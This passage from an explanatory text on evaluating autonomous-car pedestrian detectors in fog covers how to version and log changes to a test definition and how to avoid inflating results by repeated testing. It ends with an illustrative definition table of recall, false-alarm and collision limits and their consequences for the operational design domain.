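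Chen's correction is a good example of how to change a score after the fact. Chen fixed a demonstrable error, applied the correction to all four agents, and kept the old and new results side by side. Chen also published a log of departures from the original plan, including dropping one agent after a pilot test.

A team developing a detector could follow a similar routine:

- Give each version of the definition a number and date, and fix it before the test starts.
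- Record the reason for every change, the evidence for it and who approved it.
- Apply the new version to every detector already tested, and report both verdicts.
- Decide the final verdict on test data that nobody used to make the revision.

With a log like this, a team could answer the question NHTSA asked Tesla about whether the definition of "regressions" had changed over time. The team can tighten a limit immediately after a dangerous pass, but should loosen one only with evidence other than the detector's own score, such as a braking test.

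Fresh data can show that a revision achieved little. Chang and colleagues adjusted the numbers in their rules using one part of their data and tested the revised rules on another. Agreement with people rose from 80.9% to 81.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated splits.

The team also has to count its attempts. If a detector's true recall is 0.78, its measured recall on 1,000 new pedestrians will reach 0.80 about 6% of the time. Over five new test sets, the chance that it reaches 0.80 at least once is 28%. The team should therefore log every test and retest only after a real change to the detector or the definition.

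### An illustrative definition for fog

The definition below is an example with invented limits for a prototype with a safety driver on a closed track. It measures recall between 25 and 50 metres because the car in the braking example needs about 23.5 metres to react and stop. The upper end of the visibility range follows a French road standard that counts visibility above 400 metres as no fog (cited in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*). Meteorologists put the boundary at 1,000 metres. The tester simulates the fog because datasets of real fog usually lack visibility measurements, according to *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026).

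The sample sizes give 95% confidence at each visibility. For example, 300 approaches without a collision show that the true collision rate is below one in 100. A public road would need a far stricter limit and many more approaches.

| Item | Illustrative definition |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.1, dated 1 December 2026. Adds a false-alarm limit because version 1.0 passed a planted fault of 500 imaginary pedestrians. |
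| System | One forward camera at ten frames a second, confidence threshold fixed at 0.40, top speed 50 km/h. |
| Condition | Uniform fog in daylight. |
| Ranges | Visibility of 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400 metres. Every limit applies at each visibility separately. |
| Exclusions | Night, patchy fog, rain and a wet lens, which need their own definitions. Recall leaves out pedestrians whom fewer than four of five people can see in the foggy image. People decide this before the detector runs, and those pedestrians stay in the approach test. |
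| Metrics | Recall for pedestrians 25 to 50 metres away, imaginary pedestrians in the car's path, and collisions in simulated approaches to a pedestrian. |
| Limits | Recall of at least 0.90, fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 images, and fewer than one collision per 100 approaches. An inconclusive result counts as failure. |
| Sample size at each visibility | 2,000 pedestrians from separate scenes, of whom the detector must find at least 1,825. 5,000 separate images with an empty path and at most one false alarm. 300 varied approaches without a collision. |
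| Real-fog check | Repeat the ten passes and ten failures closest to the limits in a fog chamber, three times each. |
| System consequence | If the detector meets every limit, the car may drive at up to 50 km/h at that visibility. If it fails on recall or collisions, the team repeats the approaches at 30 km/h, and the car may drive at that speed if none ends in a collision. If it fails that test or the false-alarm limit, that visibility leaves the operational design domain. Outside the domain, the car slows down and alerts the safety driver early enough to take over. |
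| Triggers for review | A new detector, camera, threshold or planner. A collision or emergency intervention in fog. More than two changed verdicts in the fog chamber. A newly discovered group of at least 50 pedestrians with recall below 0.80. Twelve months without a review. |
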